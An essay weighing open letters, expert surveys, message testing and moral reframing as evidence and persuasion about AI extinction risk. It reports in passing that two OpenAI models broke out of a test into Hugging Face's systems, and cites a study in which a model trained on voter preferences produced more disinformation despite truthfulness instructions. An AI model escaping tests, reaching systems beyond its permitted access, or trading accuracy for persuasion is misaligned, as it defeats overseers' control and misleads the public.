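The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly. It mentions propaganda and lost jobs before "loss of control of our civilization". The institute has collected 31,810 signatures. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its staff wrote the letter with a few advisers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers first heard of it when they were asked to sign.

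Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's web page, *Statement on AI Risk*, labels each signer as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Dario Amodei of Anthropic is in the first group and Sam Altman of OpenAI is in the second. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and it pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

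In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus on safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some of the less expected signers, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, and the number of signers has since passed 134,000.

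The fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, its central request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers at launch, all employees of companies building the most advanced models. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even so, the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause".

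Of the four letters, only the March 2023 letter asked companies to stop training their strongest models immediately. A campaigner who said that a thousand insiders had called for a halt would therefore be wrong.

### When a signature is testimony

A signature is testimony if the signer is using it to state their view on something they are in a position to know. How much it should count depends on whether the signer is competent to judge the claim, believes it, and judged it independently.

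The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose which experts to trust when she can't follow their arguments. He suggested looking at how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. She can learn from an open letter's signatures who agrees and something about their credentials, but not who argues well. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about human extinction for her to check.

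Signers' credentials vary widely within a single list. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the July signatures, copied on launch day. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The recruiter may have heard a lot of worried talk at work, but she probably can't judge whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A headline total counts her and a chief scientist equally. Another 267 signers were anonymous, so readers can't check their credentials, though these signers at least aren't signing to be admired by the public.

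Signers' interests are harder to judge. The July signers asked for limits on their own industry, which suggests they were sincere. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so most signers weren't defying their employers. And a company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too.

Even a competent and sincere signer has endorsed only the letter's text. Seventy of the July signers left comments, and their views vary widely. One Anthropic employee doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. A Google researcher warns that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care. Another Anthropic employee calls the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned.

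Nate Soares thinks the letter's wording hid how frightened some signers were. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a commentary in which Soares suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while signers can take it to mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. That defence is incomplete on the trickery account. If the drafters wanted readers to miss the worst of what signers feared, they were trying to induce a belief they thought was false, even if that belief understated the danger. A better defence is that a joint statement can contain only what every signer accepts, and that signers were free to say more under their own names.

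### Followers who think for themselves

Goldman was wary of treating the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. However many followers he has, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong.

Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that numbers can matter even when people depend on the same source. If a follower checks whether the source is reliable and watches for signs of error, her agreement is partly her own. Suppose a researcher who has never thought about extinction reads Hinton's warning and signs a letter. If she would have signed whether or not the warning was sound, her name adds no evidence to his. If she is twice as likely to sign when the warning is sound as when it isn't, her signature doubles the odds that it is sound, even though she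 got the idea from him.

The best sign of this kind of independence is a past refusal to sign something similar. Dean Ball, a policy writer, attacked the 2025 statement. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball thought that any real policy for carrying it out "would not feel nice to sign", and he feared a global body with too much power. Nine months later, by then at OpenAI, he signed the July letter. thezvi declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause but signed the two statements that followed. Readers can learn more from either man's signature than from the signature of someone who signs every warning about AI.

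### How many independent opinions is that?

Most signers are neither slavish followers nor complete strangers to one another. A standard result in statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* signers gives an equally reliable estimate of the danger, and that the errors of any two signers have a correlation of *r*. Averaging the estimates leaves (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance of a single one. Averaging *m* fully independent estimates would leave 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

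*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 signers and a correlation of 0.1, *m* is 1,000/100.9, or about ten.

| Correlation between signers' errors | 100 signers count as | 1,000 signers count as | 100,000 signers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The list can never count for more than 1/*r* independent opinions, however long it grows. If the correlation were 0.1 for the 2025 statement, its growth from 32,214 signatures soon after launch to 134,015 would have added less than a hundredth of one independent opinion, even if every new signer had been an expert.

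These figures only illustrate the point, because nobody has measured *r* for these letters, and signing is a yes-or-no choice rather than an estimate. *r* also has to measure the correlation between the signers' errors, not just their agreement. Two doctors who each examine a broken leg will probably agree because the leg is broken, but if they both relied on the same blurred X-ray, they could easily be wrong together. AI researchers who have read the same few essays and share a workplace are more like the doctors who relied on the same X-ray.

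This makes it valuable to have signers from different companies. Of the July signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. If the correlation between signers' opinions were 0.1 within each company and zero between companies, these signers would count as about 38 independent opinions instead of ten. The true correlation between companies is surely above zero, because researchers change employers and read one another's work. Still, Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, had a point when he told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking.

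Ten independent experts are also a good deal of evidence. Most people would have an operation on the advice of two.

### Long lists and missing names

A list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined. According to a tally that thezvi quotes, which uses rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers on launch day made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, or about 4 percent overall. thezvi adds that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on them.

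Some of the 96 percent who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter. People decline to sign statements they agree with because they dislike a word, don't feel expert enough or don't want the attention, and many employees may not have heard of the letter that day. But a list of about 1,100 names could have come from a workforce in which 5 percent were worried or one in which 60 percent were. The organisers could narrow that range by publishing how many people they asked and how many said no. The Center for AI Safety did this in small part in 2023 when it mentioned Meta.

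A long list of signatures can also attract more signatures. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people see that many others have endorsed a belief and sensibly stop relying on their own judgement. Late signers then make the list look stronger without adding their own judgement. Organisers can reduce this effect by gathering signatures privately and publishing them together, provided they don't tell potential signers who else has agreed.

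Some signers may feel a more ordinary pressure. When a chief executive signs a letter without inviting disagreement, a junior employee may wonder whether her manager will look for her name. On the pressure account, that could be manipulation if someone was relying on her worry. There is little sign of such pressure in July, though. Amodei signed, but about nine in ten of his employees had not by that evening.

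The Future of Life Institute admitted that somebody had maliciously added people who had not signed to its March 2023 open letter before the organisers were ready to publish, and it tightened its checks. It also conceded that some of the real signers did not fully agree with the text.

AI companies say that they can't slow down alone because a rival would overtake them, so each needs to know how many others would slow down too. For that one question, a thousand signers count as a thousand even if they all got the idea from Hinton. One Google engineer said he signed in July because he thought coordination would become possible once people in every laboratory, and in both America and China, could see that the rest felt the same way. The number of signers is a relevant reason here, and telling people about it is rational persuasion. But signing a request for tools takes little commitment, so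 the letter is weak evidence that anyone would actually stop.

### What a celebrity's signature can show

Prince Harry probably knows no more than most newspaper readers about whether developers could control a superintelligence. If a campaigner uses his name to suggest that the danger is real, she is inviting people to trust him on a subject he hasn't studied.

She can honestly use it to show that the demand for a ban isn't limited to one party. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice agree about very little, but both signed, and their signatures support this point even if their reasons have nothing in common. The views of people who aren't scientists are relevant to the 2025 statement because it makes public support one of its conditions for lifting the ban.

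Famous signers are still a poor measure of how broad that support is. An organiser with good contacts could find a royal, a populist and an actor to sign for many causes. A random sample avoids this problem, and the institute commissioned a poll to accompany its statement. Transformer reports that 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI, and that another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. These figures are much better evidence of breadth than signatures are, and they suggest that the statement has far more support than its 134,015 names indicate.

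Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went beyond this evidence when he said at the launch that "experts want to ban it". Some very distinguished experts do want a ban, but the list can't show that most do, because nobody knows how many would have refused to sign.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up survey, the group asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems mattered more (often climate change), 23 percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so some of them might still support action against a risk they ranked lower.

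The 59 percent figure shows that the demand is popular, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since many people on both sides were guessing. One man, for example, disagreed because Siri couldn't reliably transcribe his text messages.

### Did half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction?

Surveys avoid some faults of open letters because researchers choose whom to ask and can report how many didn't answer. Campaigners can still misreport the results. In their 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology said that half of more than 700 leading academics and researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control AI and go extinct. Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls this false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

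The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), for which researchers contacted people who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences. Weiss-Blatt went through the data and found that 738 people took part, 17 percent of those invited, and that only 162 of them answered the question about losing control. Of these, 81 put the chance at 10 percent or more.

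So the claim was true of half of the 162, but Harris and Raskin were wrong to imply that all 700 had answered. This error matters less than it seems to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that questions are assigned to participants at random, so the smaller group should resemble the whole. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

A bigger problem is that 83 percent of the people invited never replied. If half of those who did reply were alarmed, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 8.5 to 91.5 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but people who find the subject interesting may be more likely to reply.

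Harris also misreported what the researchers had been asked. The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but he posted a picture of a crashed aeroplane with the message that half of them saw a 10 percent chance that "EVERYONE DIES". He could also have mentioned the researchers who weren't worried. Grace (2022), who led the survey, reports that on a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave zero.

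The complaint about small numbers largely doesn't apply to the larger survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, because at least 95 percent of participants answered each of its two types of question about extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent gave a chance of 10 percent or more, so a campaigner who says "half" is using the top of the range. In the same survey, 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A campaigner can quote both results without contradicting herself, because a person can expect a good outcome and still think the risk of extinction is far too high.

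### Why the experts disagree

People who publish at machine learning conferences know how to build AI, but that may not make them experts on whether it will escape control. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much they know about that risk. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Of the 111 respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power.

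Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that developers could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. This is some reason to suspect that signers from the same camp share errors, because they may have adopted a whole outlook instead of weighing each claim separately.

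Participants who knew the safety literature worried more, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read it. He may be right, but the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Worry could also have led people to read the literature. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, which would strengthen the pattern. He also had everyone read a short text, usually a warning about AI or another technology, and it changed their opinions little if at all.

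Some of the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Field's survey, 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Campaigners who cite the first figure and sceptics who cite the second are therefore partly citing the same people.

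## Is it manipulative to choose messages by testing them?

Message testing means trying several versions of an advert on samples of the public and running whichever moves opinion most. Companies and political parties have done it for decades, and *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes testing social media messages with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Critics of the groups that warn of AI catastrophe think the practice shows that those groups care more about what works than about what is true.

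### How a test works

The most reliable tests randomly assign people to different wordings. For example, 1,000 people might read one version of a leaflet and another 1,000 a second version, after which everybody answers the same questions. If the two groups' answers differ by more than luck would explain, the wording caused the difference.

A cheaper method is to question the same people before and after they read a message. Without a comparison group, though, the researcher can't tell whether the message changed their minds or they gave the answer they thought she wanted.

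In a dial group, people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the settings second by second, so a campaigner can see which sentences people liked. The method favours sentences that please immediately. A caveat such as "Many experts disagree" might well lower the average, even if it would help listeners understand the danger better. A scriptwriter who cut every sentence that lowered the average could therefore end up removing all her caveats.

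### Early tests

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, showed seven news items about AI and extinction to 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Before and after, it asked them to name three events that might wipe out humanity within a century. Awareness of AI as a threat rose in 52 percent of those who saw an item from The Economist, but in only about 30 percent of those who saw one from Fox News. The observatory concluded that trusted outlets work better. But with so few people per item, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the study had no comparison group.

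The Campaign for AI Safety was more explicit about its purpose. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Nik described testing billboards and a plan to test stories that could convince people of the need for a moratorium. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, which reports another 2023 experiment, states that it makes no judgement about whether raising concern is good. A campaigner who uses the results has to make that judgement, even though researchers can leave it open.

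### Jobs near the top, extinction at the bottom

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran a larger test in the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,063 people compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last.

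This method measures only how messages rank against one another. A message that people often pick as the weakest of four might still persuade them if they saw it alone. People may also be wrong about what would get them to act.

A British nonprofit, Social Change Lab, avoided the first problem in March 2026 by randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition. Extinction did badly in both this study and the American one, but the top theme differed, since environmental harms weren't among the six American themes. Warnings of extinction can still convince people, since the fearful article in Johanna's experiment raised readers' estimates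 of the risk.

The lab was open about wanting to help AI safety campaigners. In the Manifund funding appeal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's director promised evidence that they could use immediately.

### The Engagious dial groups

The research firm Engagious ran dial groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that starts with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. The speaker then describes the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models before turning to catastrophe and, finally, regulation.

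The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that talk of catastrophe no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering.

Here testing seems to have improved the argument as well as its score. A listener has some reason to distrust company heads when they talk about their own products, but he can look up a break-in. The break-in is still only one step in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

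Another change is harder to defend. The July script said that AI was making people dumber, but participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. The August script said instead that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious justifies the change only by how participants reacted. "Dehumanising" is vaguer, so listeners can't easily check it against their own experience, which may be partly why it scored better.

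The firm's summary gives no sample size, scores or sponsor. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story, because the August script differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

### The charge from Weiss-Blatt and Ng

Nirit Weiss-Blatt was already attacking message testing in 2023. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter summary of two of her posts, says she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of looking for the stories that best convince people AI will wipe them out. According to the summary, they then fitted the wording to each audience's age, gender and politics. For instance, Republicans responded better to "dangerous AI" and Democrats to "superintelligent AI". In 2026 she wrote about the British trial, and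 Reletter's *AI Panic* quotes her view that it explains a shift in "AI doomers' messaging" after years of failing to persuade people with warnings of extinction.

Her example shows a real problem, because the two phrases mean different things. A self-driving car with bad brakes is dangerous AI, but nobody would call it superintelligent. A group that promised one audience a ban on the first and another audience a ban on the second would mislead at least one of them about what it wanted. (Arguing to each audience from its own values is a different practice.)

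Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent defender of AI development, makes a distinction that Weiss-Blatt doesn't. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their honesty. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a British study whose description matches Social Change Lab's, and adds that the public already thinks data centres are much worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, people are already misinformed about the theme that came top in the British trial, and a campaigner who chose it for its score would probably misinform them further.

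But the sincere people Ng respects and the organisations he objects to can be the same. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages because they think AI might cause extinction and want laws to prevent it. Ng could reply that being sincere about extinction doesn't make someone sincere about jobs or water use. That is a fair reply to anyone who took up those subjects only after seeing the test results.

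### The reply that testing checks understanding

Campaigners can answer that testing is how anybody learns whether they were understood. Suppose Nora's leaflet warns about "superintelligence", and half her street takes that to mean a better chatbot. She knows what she meant, so she has to ask her neighbours to discover the misunderstanding. Teachers test informally too when they drop an explanation after seeing blank faces, so it would be odd to object to testing in itself.

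FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends wordings on roughly this basis. It advises speakers to stress that people design and run AI systems, because this helps the public see that people can influence AI and aren't just subject to it. The institute also wants policy to change, so it isn't neutral, but it defends its advice by pointing to what listeners come to understand.

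The reply doesn't cover most tests of AI messages, though, because those tests measured approval, concern or willingness to act. If Nora counts only the signatures each leaflet brings in, she will learn which one worked but not whether anybody understood it.

### Why an exaggeration tends to win

Suppose Nora tests two messages on large random samples. The first says that some researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, while others put the chance far lower. It raises support for a treaty by 4 points. The second says that scientists agree AI will kill us all within ten years, and it raises support by 7 points. If she goes by effect alone, she will print the second. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, since a volunteer may have written the false message in good faith and the test measures only how much each message raises support.

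The problem persists when exaggerations are rare. Suppose she tests ten drafts, nine accurate and one exaggerated. The accurate drafts score 4 on average and the exaggerated one 7, with a standard deviation of one point in each case. The exaggerated draft will still score highest about nine times in ten.

Nora needs to throw out the inaccurate drafts before the test, so that she isn't tempted to keep one that scores well. Counting exaggeration as one drawback among others isn't enough, because if she takes two points off the second message for inaccuracy, it still wins 5 to 4. She will lose three points of support by throwing it out, and a campaigner who thinks those points might save the world will find that hard to accept.

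El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, demonstrated the effect with language models. They had a model write election messages, had simulated voters choose between them, and trained the model on the winners. Its messages beat those of the untrained version about 55 percent of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent, even though they had instructed the model to stay truthful. Both the writers and the voters were language models, so the experiment is only an analogy for a human campaign. One model's social media posts also became more accurate with training. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that telling copywriters to be honest will be enough if a campaign chooses their drafts by popularity alone.

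Noggle's version of the trickery account implies that Nora's campaign manipulated nobody if no one in it noticed the exaggeration. Klenk's negligence account fits the case better, because someone who picks messages only by their effect has chosen a procedure that has no check on whether a message shows people real reasons.

Checking messages for accuracy before testing them addresses only part of Klenk's concern. Suppose Nora prints her true message over a photograph of a crying child, and the message gains 6 points instead of 4. Every word is still accurate, but she doesn't know whether the photograph helped people take in the words or distracted them from the odds.

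Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to recommending something both accounts would condemn. They discuss the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. They acknowledge that news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot, makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be. But they conclude that such vivid stories help make AI a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be".

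A rare death can be a good reason for a new law, so telling the story of one isn't manipulative in itself. But a campaigner who told it to make parents overestimate the danger would be tricking them. She could avoid this by saying what she knows about how often such deaths happen or, if nobody knows, by saying so.

### Leading with jobs when the main fear is extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms people already feel, such as threats to jobs and relationships. They expect public anger about these harms to produce safety tests, audits and liability rules, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They admit this could fail, because politicians might stop at shallow measures such as parental controls.

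People often lead with a reason that isn't their main one. A woman who wants a lower speed limit because her son is deaf may talk to her neighbours about noise. She doesn't wrong them if she thinks the noise is bad and the limit would reduce it. Likewise, a campaigner can lead with job losses if she believes AI threatens jobs and her proposal would protect them.

The second condition is harder to meet. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release won't save an accountant's job, so a petition that opens with job losses and asks for such tests gives him a reason that doesn't support what he is signing. Job loss, the theme that scored highest in the American test, is therefore a poor match for much of what Trippenbach and colleagues want. Messages about children fit better, since a safety test or a liability rule could plausibly make a chatbot less likely to harm a teenager. A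 halt to AI development would protect the accountant, but he should know that he is signing up for one.

He may also care who is asking. If he joins a campaign about redundancies and later learns that its staff regard jobs as a way of attracting people who don't worry about extinction, he will probably feel used, even if they told him nothing false. ControlAI avoids this by campaigning only on extinction. A group that wants to start with jobs could add a sentence saying that its greatest fear is that AI will kill everyone. Some people would leave after reading that, but only those who had misunderstood the group.

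The Engagious script passes this test, because its listeners hear about catastrophe before they hear what the speaker wants. But the firm planned to bring up people's present worries first and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophe. Someone who is right about data centres deserves a little more trust on other subjects, but not much more on extinction. The plan resembles Cohen's example, in which Daphne leads Gabby by fair steps to an outcome Daphne chose beforehand. The firm's plan is less secretive than Daphne's, since anyone who listens to the end can see what the script was leading up to.

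Engagious also found that participants supported its six policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies doesn't need to make extinction seem credible by association.

### What else a test could measure

Nora could test whether people understood her message by asking them who made the estimate, what it covers and whether other experts agree. A message would fail this test if it left most readers thinking all scientists agreed, even if it moved opinion by 7 points.

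She could also give them the best case against her and then ask their opinion again. If the exaggerated message's effect fell from 7 points to 1 once readers heard from Yann LeCun, while the accurate message's fell only from 4 to 3, she would have a selfish reason to prefer the accurate one, because her opponents will reach the same people sooner or later. But a message can also hold up because it taught people to distrust anyone who disagrees, so a lasting effect doesn't prove that they reasoned well. Engagious had the materials for such a test, since it tried out a "techno-optimistic" script for the other side. It judged the script's arguments weak but didn't report in its summary whether support for regulation survived them.

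A message also has to keep its meaning when people pass it on. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* describes a service that simulates retelling with models of different audiences. In its example, a complaint that AI companies have spent $175 million on elections becomes, after three retellings, a vague wish to stop tech firms from donating. Nora could run the same test with real neighbours, each explaining the leaflet to the next. If the last neighbour said that everyone was certain to die, she would need to rewrite the leaflet.

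Finally, she could tell participants how she chose the message and ask whether they minded. Most people would probably accept "we tried six accurate versions and used the clearest", but they might object to "we tried six subjects and used the one that upset you most".

### Who changed their minds at Harvard

The audience at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026 heard some counter-argument. Nate Soares spent 13 minutes making the case that AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, before the audience asked its own questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or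 similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and most people didn't change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

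A critic could say that Soares persuaded the people least able to spot his mistakes, while a campaigner could say that the experts had already heard his arguments. Both explanations predict that newcomers will change their estimates most, so that pattern doesn't show which is right. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, which might explain why two of them lowered their estimates.

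Ten people are too few to support much of a theory. Even if each expert had been as likely to move upwards as someone in the "great deal" group, there would have been about a one in twelve chance that none of them did. The experts also rated their own expertise. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. People answered the second time right after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study.

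After about an hour, the newcomers had also become more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of greater clarity. It might be, but people also feel surer after hearing a fluent speaker whose claims they can't check. Asking them in the second survey to state the best objection Kestin raised would have made it easier to tell which explanation was right.

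## Is it manipulative to argue from values one does not share?

Suppose a church invites Nora, an atheist, to talk about AI. She could give her usual reason for wanting a treaty, that AI might kill everyone. Or she could say that God put humans in charge of the Earth and they have no right to hand it over to a machine. The second argument would be moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values the audience holds, whether or not the speaker shares them. The congregation might prefer that talk, but anyone who later learned that Nora doesn't believe in God would probably wonder whether she had been sincere about the rest.

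### How well moral reframing works

Most research on moral reframing starts from the finding that American liberals tend to judge right and wrong mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews a decade of experiments that used this difference to change people's minds. In a 2013 experiment by Feinberg and Willer, some people read that pollution is dirty and disgusting, and others read about the damage it does. Conservatives who read about the dirt cared more about the environment, gave more support to laws protecting it and were more inclined to believe in climate change.

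Feinberg and Willer (2015) then tried other topics. The table shows how much more people supported each position, on a scale from 1 to 5, after the reframed argument than after the usual one.

| Position | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Audience | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Health care is a right | Uninsured people spread disease | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| Universal health care | The same | The same | Conservatives | 0.26 (possibly chance) |
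| High military spending | The military keeps America united and strong | The military helps poor people get ahead | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 |

These are respectable effects for a page of text, but the "conservatives" were not very conservative. The figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the health care experiment, which used a seven-point scale where 4 meant "moderate", the average was 3.21 and the standard deviation was 1.51, so this person would score 4.72.

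Later results are mixed. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports two experiments that tried to repeat a 2016 study by Wolsko and colleagues. Appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either experiment. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) found that a purity message did move conservatives in a sample of 699 Turkish speakers. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Feinberg, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, which suggests that tailoring messages to each party would gain little.

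A campaigner who warns that "AI might kill your family" is arguing from harm, and she may not need to tailor that message to her audience's values. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people short arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments from harm and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved only conservatives.

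Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried reframing to make conservatives less wary of AI in health care. In one experiment, 188 conservatives read either that medical AI would reduce disease and serve the nation, or that it would make good care available more fairly. Average support was almost identical in the two groups, at 6.23 and 6.26. This result is a poor guide to how a reframed warning about catastrophe would do, because a warning is meant to make people more wary, and Castelo and Ward found that conservatives already saw more risk in uses such as driverless cars.

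Reframing may also address the wrong disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Someone who thinks AI will stay under control needs evidence that it might not, and an appeal to her patriotism won't provide any. Her values matter more once she accepts the danger and asks what to do about it. If she is conservative, she may worry that a treaty would give foreigners power over her country.

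### Warnings for conservatives, progressives and believers

Several texts about AI appeal to the values of a particular audience. An appeal on Maxime Fournes's forum page suggests that American campaigners ask Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, on the grounds that national security depends on it and he might win a Nobel Peace Prize. For Britain, it invokes the country's "legacy of global influence". In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley appealed to human dignity when he told a conference of national conservatives that American ideals could not coexist with transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human limits.

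Appeals to progressives usually focus on corporate power, as in Fight for the Future's warning about the billionaires who run AI companies. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns believers that putting a human creation in the place of God is idolatry.

Most of these writers probably mean what they say. The Vatican does object to idolatry, and Fight for the Future was criticising technology companies long before it wrote about extinction. They are arguing from their own values to people who share them, which needs no special defence. Nora would need to defend using the same sentences in her talk, because she does not share the values behind them.

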